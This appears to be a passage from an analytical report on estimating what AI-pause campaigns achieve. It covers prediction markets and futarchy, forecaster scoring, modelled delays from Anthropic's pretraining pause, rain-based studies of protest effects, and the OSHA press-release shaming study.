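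A forecaster who knows all this, but not which kind of year is coming, should give the law a 4.2 per cent chance if there is a march (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) and a 1.8 per cent chance if there isn't (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1). Both forecasts are correct, but the gap of 2.4 percentage points comes entirely from the organisers' timing. A funder who mistook it for the march's effect, and valued the law at £1 billion, would credit a useless march with £24 million. If groups march mainly when a government has turned against them, the same mistake can make a helpful march look harmful.

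*Prediction Markets are Confounded* works through a similar case, in which both the winner of an American election and the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States depend on whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea. The market probability of an attack if Hillary Clinton wins is one in three. That conditional probability is correct, but using it to choose a candidate would be a mistake.

Better wording removes some of the problem. The funder can ask what would happen if the police cancelled the march that morning because of an unrelated gas leak. A gas leak isn't evidence about ministers, so the forecaster has to think about the march itself. But only one of the two situations will ever occur, so nobody can score the answer or find out whether the forecaster is hopeless at judging the effects of marches.

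### Markets that make decisions

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed going further and letting conditional markets decide policy, a system he calls futarchy. People would first agree on a measure of success. Traders would then bet on that measure in two markets, one assuming a proposal goes ahead and the other assuming it doesn't, and the proposal would go ahead if the price in the first market was higher. A funder running a small version would pay for a march whenever traders thought the law was more likely to pass with the march than without it.

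Dynomight objected in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that "conditional probabilities are not what you need to make decisions", wherever they come from. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also thinner, richer and more active, and randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself reduces the risk only a little. A trader who knew this should still bet that people with high levels will live longer.

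Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) that he had discussed the problem in a talk in 1999 and published remedies in 2006. One is to let people with inside information about the decision trade in the market. Another is to announce the timing of the decision just before it is made, so that traders needn't fear that the decision will depend on information they don't yet have. Both remedies work by ensuring that traders learn nothing new from the decision. If traders in the example above already know that the year is a good one, they give the law a 5 per cent chance with or without the march, and the false effect disappears. In practice, though, PauseAI UK's organisers will often know things about particular MPs that no trader does.

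*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* is more skeptical. Ordinary prediction markets have a good record on events they can't influence, but that record may not carry over to decision markets, which help determine the events that traders are betting on.

The cleanest remedy is to make some decisions at random, since traders can learn nothing about ministers from a random decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject perhaps 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise accept. Occasionally cancelling a good change does less harm than adopting bad ones. The random rejections give traders a sound basis for estimating what happens without a change, although their estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

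A funder could do something similar with two possible dates for one march, or with two cities where volunteers are ready. It commits to choosing between them by coin toss, collects forecasts of what will happen under each result, and then tosses the coin. The difference between the forecasts is the forecasters' real estimate of the effect. That estimate may still be bad, because the coin toss adds no information about how ministers respond to marches.

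### How good are the forecasters?

Experts can predict the results of some social-science experiments quite well, at least as a group. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics how 15 incentives would affect online workers' effort on a dull typing task. The average forecast was close to the real results and more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts. Experts with more citations, higher academic rank or experience of similar settings were no more accurate than the others. Experts were better than non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but no better at ranking the incentives.

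Predicting which of many similar programmes will work best seems harder. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise among more than 61,000 American gym members. Outside judges failed to predict which would do best.

Experience didn't help in the typing study, which is weak evidence against the view that only experienced campaigners can judge a campaign. The evidence is weak because knowing how online workers respond to bonuses is very different from having spent 20 years around ministers. Nobody has run an equivalent test for campaigns, because Naeve and colleagues found no experiment on policy change for anyone to predict. For now, a funder who wants expert opinion should probably average a dozen independent guesses rather than rely on one eminent adviser.

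Very small probabilities are a bigger problem. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 per cent. The median was 1 in 15 million among other respondents, who first saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". Answers that differ by a factor of 750,000 depending on how the question is asked can't support a claim that a march changed a probability by one in ten thousand.

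Putting money at stake improves forecasts of unlikely events, but not enough. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, found that bets on American racehorses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 per cent of the stake on average, against 5.5 per cent for bets on favourites. So bettors pay far too much for long shots. Prediction markets also have trouble with distant events, because correcting a price can tie up money for years. Suppose a contract that pays £1 if Britain passes a pause law within three years costs 2p, and a trader thinks the real chance is 0.1 per cent. Betting against the law would tie up 98p for three years to earn 2p. A savings account would pay more, so the trader doesn't bet and the price stays at 2p.

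Checking whether forecasts of rare events are accurate can take thousands of forecasts. By the rule of three, forecasters would need about 3,000 resolved questions with no "yes" to show that events they give a 0.1 per cent chance happen no more often than that.

### Watching prices move

An event study compares the price of a contract or share just before an event with the price just after it. Economists use the method to measure how company announcements affect share prices. A campaign could apply it to a contract on whether an AI bill will pass.

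The main difficulty is that prices move all the time. Suppose the contract's price typically moves by 2 percentage points a day (its standard deviation) and a campaign event raises it by 0.1 points on average. The number of events needed for 80 per cent power is:

n = 2.8² × (2 ÷ 0.1)² = 7.84 × 400 = about 3,100

At one event a week, that would take 60 years. A single event would have to move the price by 5.6 points for an evaluator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting its effect.

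A shorter window reduces the noise. If price changes are independent from hour to hour, the typical move in one hour is 2 ÷ √24, or about 0.4 points, and the evaluator needs only about 130 events. A one-hour window would suit an announcement that traders read within minutes, but it would miss any effect that a march has on an MP who thinks about it over the weekend. The evaluator can also subtract the movement predicted from a similar contract, such as one on a bill to regulate social media. If the two contracts' daily moves have a correlation of 0.8, this reduces the number of events needed from 3,100 to about 1,100.

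Traders also anticipate events. PauseAI announces its marches weeks ahead, so the price on the day already includes most of any effect traders expect. If they were 90 per cent sure that a march would happen, the march itself moves the price by only a tenth of the effect they expect from it. An event study therefore picks up surprises, such as a crowd of 3,000 when everyone expected 300.

Anthropic's share price on 30 November 2026 shows how easy it is to read too much into one day. That morning Dario Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI, in which he revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading. This rise does not establish that investors like safety. It implies a starting price of about $91.50, and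 the shares had dipped below $83 the week before, so they had already gained more than 10 per cent in the few days before the essay. Investors may also have been reacting to the essay's several proposals for new laws.

Small prediction markets can also be manipulated. A few hundred pounds can move the price of a contract that hardly anyone trades, and an organiser whose next grant depends on that price has a reason to spend the money.

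Prices are more useful for valuing an intermediate outcome than for judging a march. If a contract on a bill jumps from 20p to 35p within an hour of a minister unexpectedly endorsing it, traders think the endorsement raised the bill's chances by about 15 percentage points. The evaluator would still have to find out whether the campaign helped win the minister over.

### Scoring the organisers

Organisers can make predictions about their own work without a prediction market. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. For each prediction, the evaluator takes the probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

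Here an organiser and an outside forecaster make four invented predictions about a march:

| Prediction | Organiser | Outsider | Did it happen? | Organiser's score | Outsider's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 300 people march | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Three national newspapers report it | 80% | 50% | No | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Five more MPs sign the letter within a month | 60% | 30% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.49 |
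| A minister meets the group within six months | 40% | 10% | No | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The outsider did slightly better, and the organiser barely beat a constant forecast of 50 per cent, but four predictions are too few to show who forecasts better. If the newspapers had turned up, the organiser would have scored 0.09 and the outsider still 0.21. If two forecasters' true average scores differ by 0.05, and the gap between them on a single question typically varies by 0.2, telling them apart takes about 125 questions. A group that makes five predictions for each event would need 25 events.

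Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe, but the score is nearly useless for rare events. A wrong probability worsens the expected score by the square of the error, so a forecaster who gives a law a 0.1 per cent chance when the true chance is 1 per cent loses only 0.009², or about 0.00008. The logarithmic score penalises such errors much more heavily, but it still needs many resolved questions.

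Organisers can also game the score, and some will be tempted to if the size of their next grant depends on it. They can pick easy questions, such as whether fewer than a million people will march, so the funder should choose the questions or at least compare the answers with an outsider's. Organisers also control some of the outcomes, so one who has predicted that few MPs will sign can improve the score by asking fewer of them.

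A funder would do better to use the predictions to find the weakest step in a campaign. If the organisers repeatedly predict turnout correctly but misjudge newspaper coverage, their plan for reaching ministers through the press needs work. These predictions don't measure a counterfactual, since the five MPs might have signed anyway. However, a group that can brief only 20 of 40 suitable MPs could choose the 20 at random and predict how many will sign in each half. It could then score both predictions, and the difference in signatures between the halves would estimate the effect of the briefing.

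### What to ask about AI policy

The best-known public forecasting questions about AI are about when it will reach certain abilities. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting sites, of a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Campaigners can use such forecasts to judge how much time they have, but not to judge the effect of a 300-person march, because new models and test results will move the forecasts far more than the march will.

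Questions about pending decisions are closer to what campaigns try to change. Will the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill become law with PauseAI UK's clause on reporting novel AI attacks? Will outside evaluators be working inside OpenAI by next summer, as Sam Altman promised in September? Will Congress pass a law by the end of 2027 that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Amodei proposed in his November essay? Each question needs a deadline, a named document that will settle it, and wording exact enough to avoid another argument like the one over whether "expects" to pause counts as a commitment.

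Anthropic's delay offers a quick test of organisers' forecasts. Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Organisers who follow the company closely could estimate now how likely training is to start by 31 January, and find out within two months whether it did.

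### What a six-week delay is worth

To calculate expected value, the funder has to estimate both the change in an outcome's probability and the outcome's value. Forecasting models can help with the second estimate when the value lies mostly in the time the outcome gains.

The delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely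 more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The model starts from a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It extends the trend to the point where AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, adjusting for growth in computing power and for the help that AI already gives researchers. It then simulates how AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI can replace the human researchers too. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different assumptions.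 In most of these simulations, better software accounts for more of the progress than bigger training runs do.

That structure largely explains the small number. Anthropic has postponed one training run, but its researchers are still looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find by then. The company can also keep improving the models it has already pretrained. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make both points about a different idea, a cap on how well pretrained models may predict text. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into AI that can do all AI research. They also warn that once a company drops such a cap, its stock of unused discoveries would let it catch up quickly. In the model, the six-week delay has the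 same effect as stopping about 6 per cent of progress for 42 days.

Other measures have much larger effects in the same model. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports an independent run of the project's model to estimate the effect of such waits. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a 15 per cent cap on the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable.

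| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
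| 15 per cent cap on computing power | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A wait has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to every new model, so each generation of AI starts helping with research later.

These numbers depend on a good deal of guesswork. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameters are based on data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing a single parameter could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The estimated delays are probably less sensitive to these guesses than the dates are, because the runs with and without the measure use the same guesses. But if training runs matter more, relative to software, than the project assumes, the estimate of 2 to 3 days is too low.

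A median can also mislead a funder, because expected value depends on the mean. If nine simulations in ten give a delay of 2.5 days and one in ten gives the full 42, the median is 2.5 days but the mean is about 6.5. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that making companies use older models for AI research has its largest effect when progress is fastest, which is also when the project thinks the danger is greatest.

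Counting the days gained also leaves out how Anthropic uses the six weeks. If it uses them to stop a foreign government from stealing the model, the benefit could be much larger than 2 to 3 days of extra time. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which might slow it more than postponing the run does.

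Even so, the estimate should change how a funder scores a win like this one. Suppose the funder values each day of postponement at £10 million and believes a campaign raised the chance of the delay by one in a thousand. The campaign was then worth £420,000 if the funder counts all 42 days, over four times what PauseAI UK spends in a year, but only £25,000 if it counts 2.5 days. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also a guess, because nobody has yet shown that campaigners had any part in Anthropic's decision.

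## What do studies of protest imply for a march of a few hundred people?

Researchers have measured the effects of hundreds of protests at once, though nobody can measure the effect of one march on one law. The best of these studies are natural experiments, which use chance events, usually the weather, in place of random assignment. One found that each extra protester won a party more than 12 extra votes. A funder has to decide how much of that effect applies to a march of 300 people in King's Cross.

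### How rain can replace a coin toss

Places with big protests differ from places with small ones. If a town holds a large climate march and later votes for greener candidates, the march may have changed minds, or the town may have been green already. Rain helps separate these explanations because it keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to politics.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, applied this idea to the Tea Party, an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline, its supporters held rallies in 542 counties, with an average of 815 people at each. The researchers compared 588 counties that got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that got less. Some counties are wet every April and may also vote differently, so the researchers compared counties with similar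 chances of rain. They also adjusted for population, income, race and earlier election results.

Rain reduced the share of a county's population that protested by 0.082 percentage points, which was about half the average turnout. In the congressional elections of November 2010, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 points lower in the counties where it had rained. Dividing the lost votes by the lost protesters gives the number of votes per protester:

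1.04 ÷ 0.082 = about 12.7

The published figure, calculated before rounding, is 12.59 votes, with a standard error of 4.21, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21 votes. Democratic votes hardly changed, which suggests that the rallies mostly brought out more Republican voters and converted few Democrats.

The division is valid only if rain affected the election solely by keeping protesters away. Madestam and colleagues accept that this may be false. A wet rally may be less inspiring to the people who attend, and it gets less press. Newspapers in rainy areas ran 20 to 25 per cent fewer articles about the Tea Party that week. If these effects changed votes, 12.59 is too high, because it includes losses that the rain caused in other ways. The comparison of wet and dry counties would still show that the rallies mattered, because it doesn't need the division.

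### Testing the method on days without a protest

A placebo test repeats the analysis with rain from days when nobody protested. If rain on an ordinary April day in 1994 correlates with the 2010 election results as strongly as rain on the day of the rallies does, something other than the rallies is producing the pattern. Such patterns can arise because neighbouring counties tend to get rain at the same time and often vote alike, so 2,758 counties provide much less information than 2,758 independent observations would.

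Madestam and colleagues ran the test on 627 placebo days, all in April between 1980 and 2008. Only 3.7 per cent of those days produced a larger apparent fall in the Republican share of the vote, and 9.1 per cent produced a larger change in either direction. By the ordinary standard error, chance should produce a change that large only about 2.5 per cent of the time. So the effect on the election is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the standard error implies. The evidence is stronger when the researchers combine all their measures, including later rallies, donations, opinions and votes in Congress, because no placebo day produced as large a combined fall.

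*Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, did badly on the same kind of test. It used rain to estimate how the Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's death affected the 2020 presidential election. The researchers tried nine placebo periods, and six gave statistically significant "effects", when chance alone should give fewer than one. Rain in the fortnight starting on 29 April, almost a month before Floyd died, appeared to matter nearly as much as rain during the protests. The researchers suggest that a wet April often comes before a wet June. They may be right, but the rain results still can't show that the protests affected the election.

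The researchers also compared similar counties with and without protests, a method that doesn't depend on rain. King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact* reports a rise of 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in the Democratic vote share. This method assumes that, without the protests, the vote share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of counties, which nobody can check directly.

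### Earth Day and the Women's March

On 22 April 1970, between 20 and 25 million people, about one American in ten, took part in the first Earth Day. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) examines what happened afterwards in places where the weather was unusually bad that day. Ten to 20 years later, people there were less supportive of public spending on the environment, especially those who had been under 20 in 1970. These places also had more carbon monoxide in the air and more babies born with congenital abnormalities. Rain on other days that April generally made no difference.

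The effects were modest. One standard deviation more rain was associated with 0.08 standard deviations more opposition to environmental spending among the younger group and 0.13 standard deviations more birth abnormalities. The evidence on pollution is weaker than the rest, because only one of five pollutants, carbon monoxide, showed a clear effect. But the study is good evidence that an event can have effects long after any evaluator has stopped looking, since the carbon monoxide effect became significant only in the mid-1970s.

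Earth Day was also quite unlike a march. About 10,000 high schools took part, and many communities spent the day planting trees or picking up litter. In Albion, Michigan, volunteers cleaned up a stretch of river that is still a park. Some of the later benefits may have come from work like this rather than from anyone's demands.

The Women's March of January 2017 drew over four million people. Rain didn't predict attendance, so researchers used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather measures that did. Where the weather favoured the march, turnout was higher in the 2018 congressional elections, and women and candidates from other under-represented groups won a larger share of the vote. The effect was about three votes per marcher, a quarter of the Tea Party figure. Searching through many weather measures makes a chance pattern more likely, so this result deserves less trust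 than the Tea Party one.

### Most protest waves changed little

One reviewer of these natural experiments, who disclosed a donation to PauseAI US, pooled the Tea Party and Women's March results and left out the Black Lives Matter result because of the failed placebo test. In the pooled estimate, an extra 1 per cent of a county's population protesting raises the favoured candidates' vote share by 11.95 percentage points (standard error 4.00). The reviewer is 90 per cent confident that protests work in certain contexts, but is unsure how far the results generalise.

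Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, reached a much gloomier conclusion using a different method. They used a database of 110,000 American protests and similar events to identify 14 waves between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as guns, immigration, the climate and women's rights. For each wave they tracked tweets, Google searches and answers to surveys, one of which had about 500,000 respondents in total. They compared the whole country before and after each wave began, and compared counties that had a protest with counties that had none.

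Tweets and searches rose sharply but returned to normal within about two weeks. Opinions barely moved, and in the county comparison Gethin and Pons could rule out an average change of more than one percentage point in people's policy views. A revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), adds official election results and the behaviour of politicians, and again reports minimal effects. In both versions the exception is Black Lives Matter. Liberal answers to questions about race rose by about four points nationally after Floyd's death, but Gethin and Pons can't rule out that the killing and its news coverage, rather than the protests, caused the rise.

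The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Protests can work in certain contexts even if only a few succeed, and Black Lives Matter may be one of those few. But a funder needs to know how likely a particular march is to work. Surveys tracked policy views for at least ten of the 14 waves and found a clear change after only one, so a fair base rate is at most one in ten. Even the smallest of those waves brought out thousands of people.

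The designs also measure different things. Studies that use rain estimate the effect of a rally being larger or smaller, while the main comparison in Gethin and Pons treats a county with 20 protesters the same as one with 20,000, because more than half of the events in the database had no attendance figure. That could hide an effect of large protests. Their surveys were also less precise about voting than about policy. They could rule out only changes in support for Donald Trump above three points, so they could have missed an effect as large as the Tea Party's, where good weather raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.55 points. But imprecision can't be the whole explanation, since the election results in the revised version should be more precise than the surveys.

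The studies differ more on opinions. People in districts with dry Tea Party rallies were 5.7 points more likely to support the movement strongly. With about 1,100 respondents, the standard error was 2.5 points, so only an estimate of about five points or more could have been statistically significant. As with the small polls discussed earlier, the true effect was probably smaller.

The movements themselves probably differed too. Local Tea Party organisers often first met at the rallies. By 2010, counties that had stayed dry for the rallies had 13 per cent more organisers, and roughly twice as many people at the next year's rallies. Gethin and Pons describe many recent movements as spontaneous and short of stable leaders. *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized*, a 2026 Brookings commentary, argues that mobilisation changes policy only when it is sustained and comes with continuing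 legislative advocacy. The Tea Party results fit that view, though nobody has compared organised and disorganised movements in a natural experiment.

Another possibility is that protests work through national news. People in every county see the same television coverage, so a comparison between counties would miss its effect even if it changed opinion nationwide. A study of voter registrations in 2,136 counties found no response to local Black Lives Matter protests, perhaps because people had already seen so much of the movement on screen.

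### Three hundred marchers and 3,800 votes

AI protests in 2026 have been small, with about 300 people in London in February and nearly 200 in San Francisco in March. Attendance figures are often unreliable, and an evaluator should prefer a reporter's count to an organiser's, including for October's protests in the United States and the London marches of November and December. Even for the Tea Party rallies, three sources gave such different counts that the national total could have been anywhere from 440,000 to 810,000.

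If each London marcher had the same effect as a Tea Party protester, the February march would be worth 300 × 12.59, or about 3,800 votes. The statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of 1,300 to 6,300. A pessimist could then make three further adjustments:

| Assumption | Votes per marcher | Votes from 300 marchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published Tea Party estimate | 12.6 | 3,800 |
| The highest attendance counts were right | 6.1 | 1,800 |
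| Researchers left as many failures unpublished | 3.3 | 1,000 |
| Neighbouring counties inflate the estimate | 1.1 | 330 |

The first adjustment matters because the published estimate uses the average of the three attendance counts. Using the highest counts instead, rain kept away about twice as many people, so the estimated number of votes per protester falls by about half.

The second adjustment deals with publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave others unpublished. A critic in the discussion of *Protest movements* noted that if researchers ran 1,000 studies of a useless tactic, about 50 would give significant results by chance, and a reviewer who saw only those might think the evidence strong. To test for this, the reviewer who pooled the natural experiments added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The pooled estimate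 fell from 11.95 to 6.43 and was no longer statistically significant. This is a harsh test, because there may be no unpublished failures.

The last adjustment comes from an earlier draft of the Black Lives Matter study, which found that the usual method overstated the effect of a county's own protests by a factor of three, because votes in neighbouring counties move together. Applying that factor to the Tea Party is a guess, and it may remove too much, since a funder would also want to count any votes that a protest wins in neighbouring counties.

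It is harder to quantify whether a march this small has any effect. Three hundred people is fewer than the Tea Party average of 815, but the crowds are broadly comparable. However, each Tea Party rally was one of hundreds on the same day. Newspapers covered a national movement, and someone who missed the rally in one town could join the group in the next. London's 300 marchers were also about 0.003 per cent of the city's population, compared with an average of 0.16 per cent for the Tea Party. The data do not show whether an effect measured at the higher share scales linearly down to the lower one.

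Tea Party supporters could also act on their anger by voting for a Republican candidate at an election 19 months later. A British voter who starts to worry about AI can do the same only if a candidate with a real chance of winning promises a pause. Without such a candidate, the march might change as many minds as the Tea Party protests did without changing any votes.

Even 3,800 votes would be about six per constituency if they were spread across Britain, and PauseAI wants a treaty rather than a change of government. The closest evidence on policy is that members of Congress from districts where rallies had dry weather voted more conservatively afterwards, by about one vote in 24 during 2010. But those rallies took place among the members' own voters. Any effect of the London march would have come mostly through national news and the attention of ministers, which a comparison of wet and dry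 places would not detect.

Evidence from outside the United States is thin. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Protests*, compared the number of economics papers about each country with the number of protests there, and found Britain among the most neglected. A German study by Brehm and Gruhl, cited in Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), found that Germans were 1.2 per cent more likely to report concern about the climate in the 14 days after a climate protest. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has a reason to pick out favourable studies, but this effect is small enough to be believable.

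So the funder can't use these studies to estimate how much a march changes the probability of a pause law, which its calculation requires. They are more useful for predicting how a march affects the movement itself. In the Tea Party data, every 11 extra protesters produced about one extra local organiser, and every ten produced about eight extra protesters the following year. At those rates, the February march would mean about 28 new organisers for PauseAI and Pull the Plug, and about 240 extra people at a march in February 2027. The groups can count both. If only three new organisers appeared, the Tea Party is a poor guide to AI marches, and the funder should trust the estimate of 3,800 votes even less.

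### When a protest backfires

The best evidence that protests can backfire comes from the American civil rights era. Rain also reduced rioting in the spring of 1968, so researchers could compare places that had violent protests with places kept calmer by rain. Violence probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in that year's presidential election. In counties near nonviolent protests between 1960 and 1972, Democratic candidates gained 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. This second result is weaker because, without a comparison based on rain, people may have chosen to protest where opinion was already moving.

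Gethin and Pons likewise find that recent protests generally caused no political backlash unless they became violent. This agrees with the Just Stop Oil surveys, which found no loss of support for climate policies even though most people disliked the protests. But nonviolence doesn't always prevent backlash. The Poor People's Campaign of 1968, a peaceful movement for economic justice, had no clear effect on congressional elections overall, but in the South, where the public was most hostile to civil rights, its protests were associated with lower Democratic support and lower turnout.

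Most people in Britain and the United States already have doubts about AI, so a peaceful march for a pause is unlikely to provoke that kind of public hostility. Anton Leicht's worry that protesters will discredit more serious organisations is more plausible, but studies of votes or polls would not detect that damage.

Violence by someone linked to the cause is a much more serious risk. The attacker could be a former volunteer, or a stranger who had read the group's leaflets, and newspapers would probably still mention the group. A campaign's peaceful record can't rule this out. By the rule of three, 30 peaceful marches are compatible with a risk of up to about 10 per cent per march.

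The funder can include this risk in its calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next march raises the chance of such an attack by one in a thousand, and that an attack would cut the chance of a pause law from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The march would then reduce the chance of the law by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. If the law is worth £1 billion, the expected loss is £10,000, a tenth of the benefit assumed for the march earlier. If the march raised the chance of an attack by one in a hundred, the expected loss would cancel the whole benefit. The march could also lower the risk of an attack by giving frightened people something peaceful to do, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

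An evaluator might well miss the damage. If an attack lowered support for a pause by two percentage points, two ordinary polls of 1,000 people, one before and one after, would have only about a 14 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant fall. If support fell by five points, the chance would be about 60 per cent.

Whether a protest appears to have worked can also depend on when its effects are measured. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* describes daily surveys of 85,106 adults between March and August 2020, in which some people became more conservative after the protests. An evaluator who reported that summer would have concluded that the protests backfired, even though the counties with protests had moved towards the Democrats by the November election.

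Organisers can check whether the protests backfired where that would do the most harm. They could have an outsider interview both MPs who signed the group's letter and MPs who refused, to find out whether the protests contributed to the refusals. They could check whether opponents use pictures of the marches in their own campaigns, since opponents would be unlikely to publicise marches they thought were helping the cause. And they could ask the quieter AI safety organisations, which meet the same officials, whether those meetings became harder to get after a march.

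## How can the effect of shaming a company be estimated?

Shaming is publicising a breach of a norm or a promise in order to change the behaviour of the culprit or of others watching. PauseAI tried it in 2025, when it accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Companies are in some ways easier to study than electorates because they can change course within weeks and they publish dated documents that help an evaluator check whether they did.

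### Who acts on the publicity

Bad publicity matters to a company mainly if somebody might act on it. Customers might leave. Starbucks, for example, stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after an American regulator publicised safety violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Staff might resign or press their managers to change, and regulators might investigate. Other companies might also fix the same problem to avoid being named next, and an evaluator who watches only the target will miss this deterrent effect.

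Investors might also sell their shares. Share prices are available for 342 protests against American companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. On average, the target's share price fell by 1 per cent more than the market's movements would predict. But that fall is measured from 20 days before the protest to five days after, so it may include the effect of whatever bad news provoked the protest. Without the 68 protests that coincided with other company news, such as a merger or layoffs, the fall was 0.4 per cent. Over just the day of the protest and the day before, it was 0.3 per cent.

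Larger crowds made no detectable difference to the share price, but longer newspaper reports were associated with larger falls. Share prices fell less at companies that the newspaper had already covered heavily. An evaluator can't use the share price to judge a single protest. If a share typically moves by 1.5 per cent a day, an evaluator would need about 390 protests to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-day fall of 0.3 per cent.

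### When a regulator named offenders

The best causal evidence on shaming comes from American workplaces. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects them, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cut-off as a natural experiment. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but it is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA didn't announce the cut-off, so managers couldn't aim to stay just below it.

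Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. In Johnson's 2017 draft, neighbours of firms just above the cut-off had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection. Dividing the two numbers, as the Tea Party researchers did with votes and protesters, gives the effect of one release:

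0.45 ÷ 0.26 = about 1.7 fewer violations

Neighbours of firms below the cut-off averaged 2.36 violations, so this was a fall of 73 per cent. Serious accidents also fell, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.04).

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, told Safety+Health (*‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020) that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release. Comparing the two sides of the cut-off largely addresses his objection, because those other things should be about the same on both. Johnson also tried other penalty amounts as imaginary cut-offs and found no effect at any of them. Before 2009, the $40,000 cut-off made a difference only in the two regions that already used it.

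The published paper equates one press release with 210 inspections. Johnson explained the calculation to Safety+Health. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspected about 311 workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations there were about 30 per cent lower. An inspection reduces later violations at the workplace itself by about 48 per cent. That gives:

311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 = about 194 inspections

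The remaining gap is probably due to rounding. The 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, because it counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 kilometres. The result also depends on how well inspections work, for which Johnson's draft cites a range of 28 to 48 per cent. At 28 per cent, one release would be worth about 330 inspections.

Press releases improved safety only where unions were strong. Johnson argues that workers used the publicity to demand safer conditions, which they could do only where they had bargaining power. He also tested whether managers were just learning what inspectors looked for. If so, they would have fixed mainly the kinds of violation that the press release described, but they improved at least as much on other kinds.

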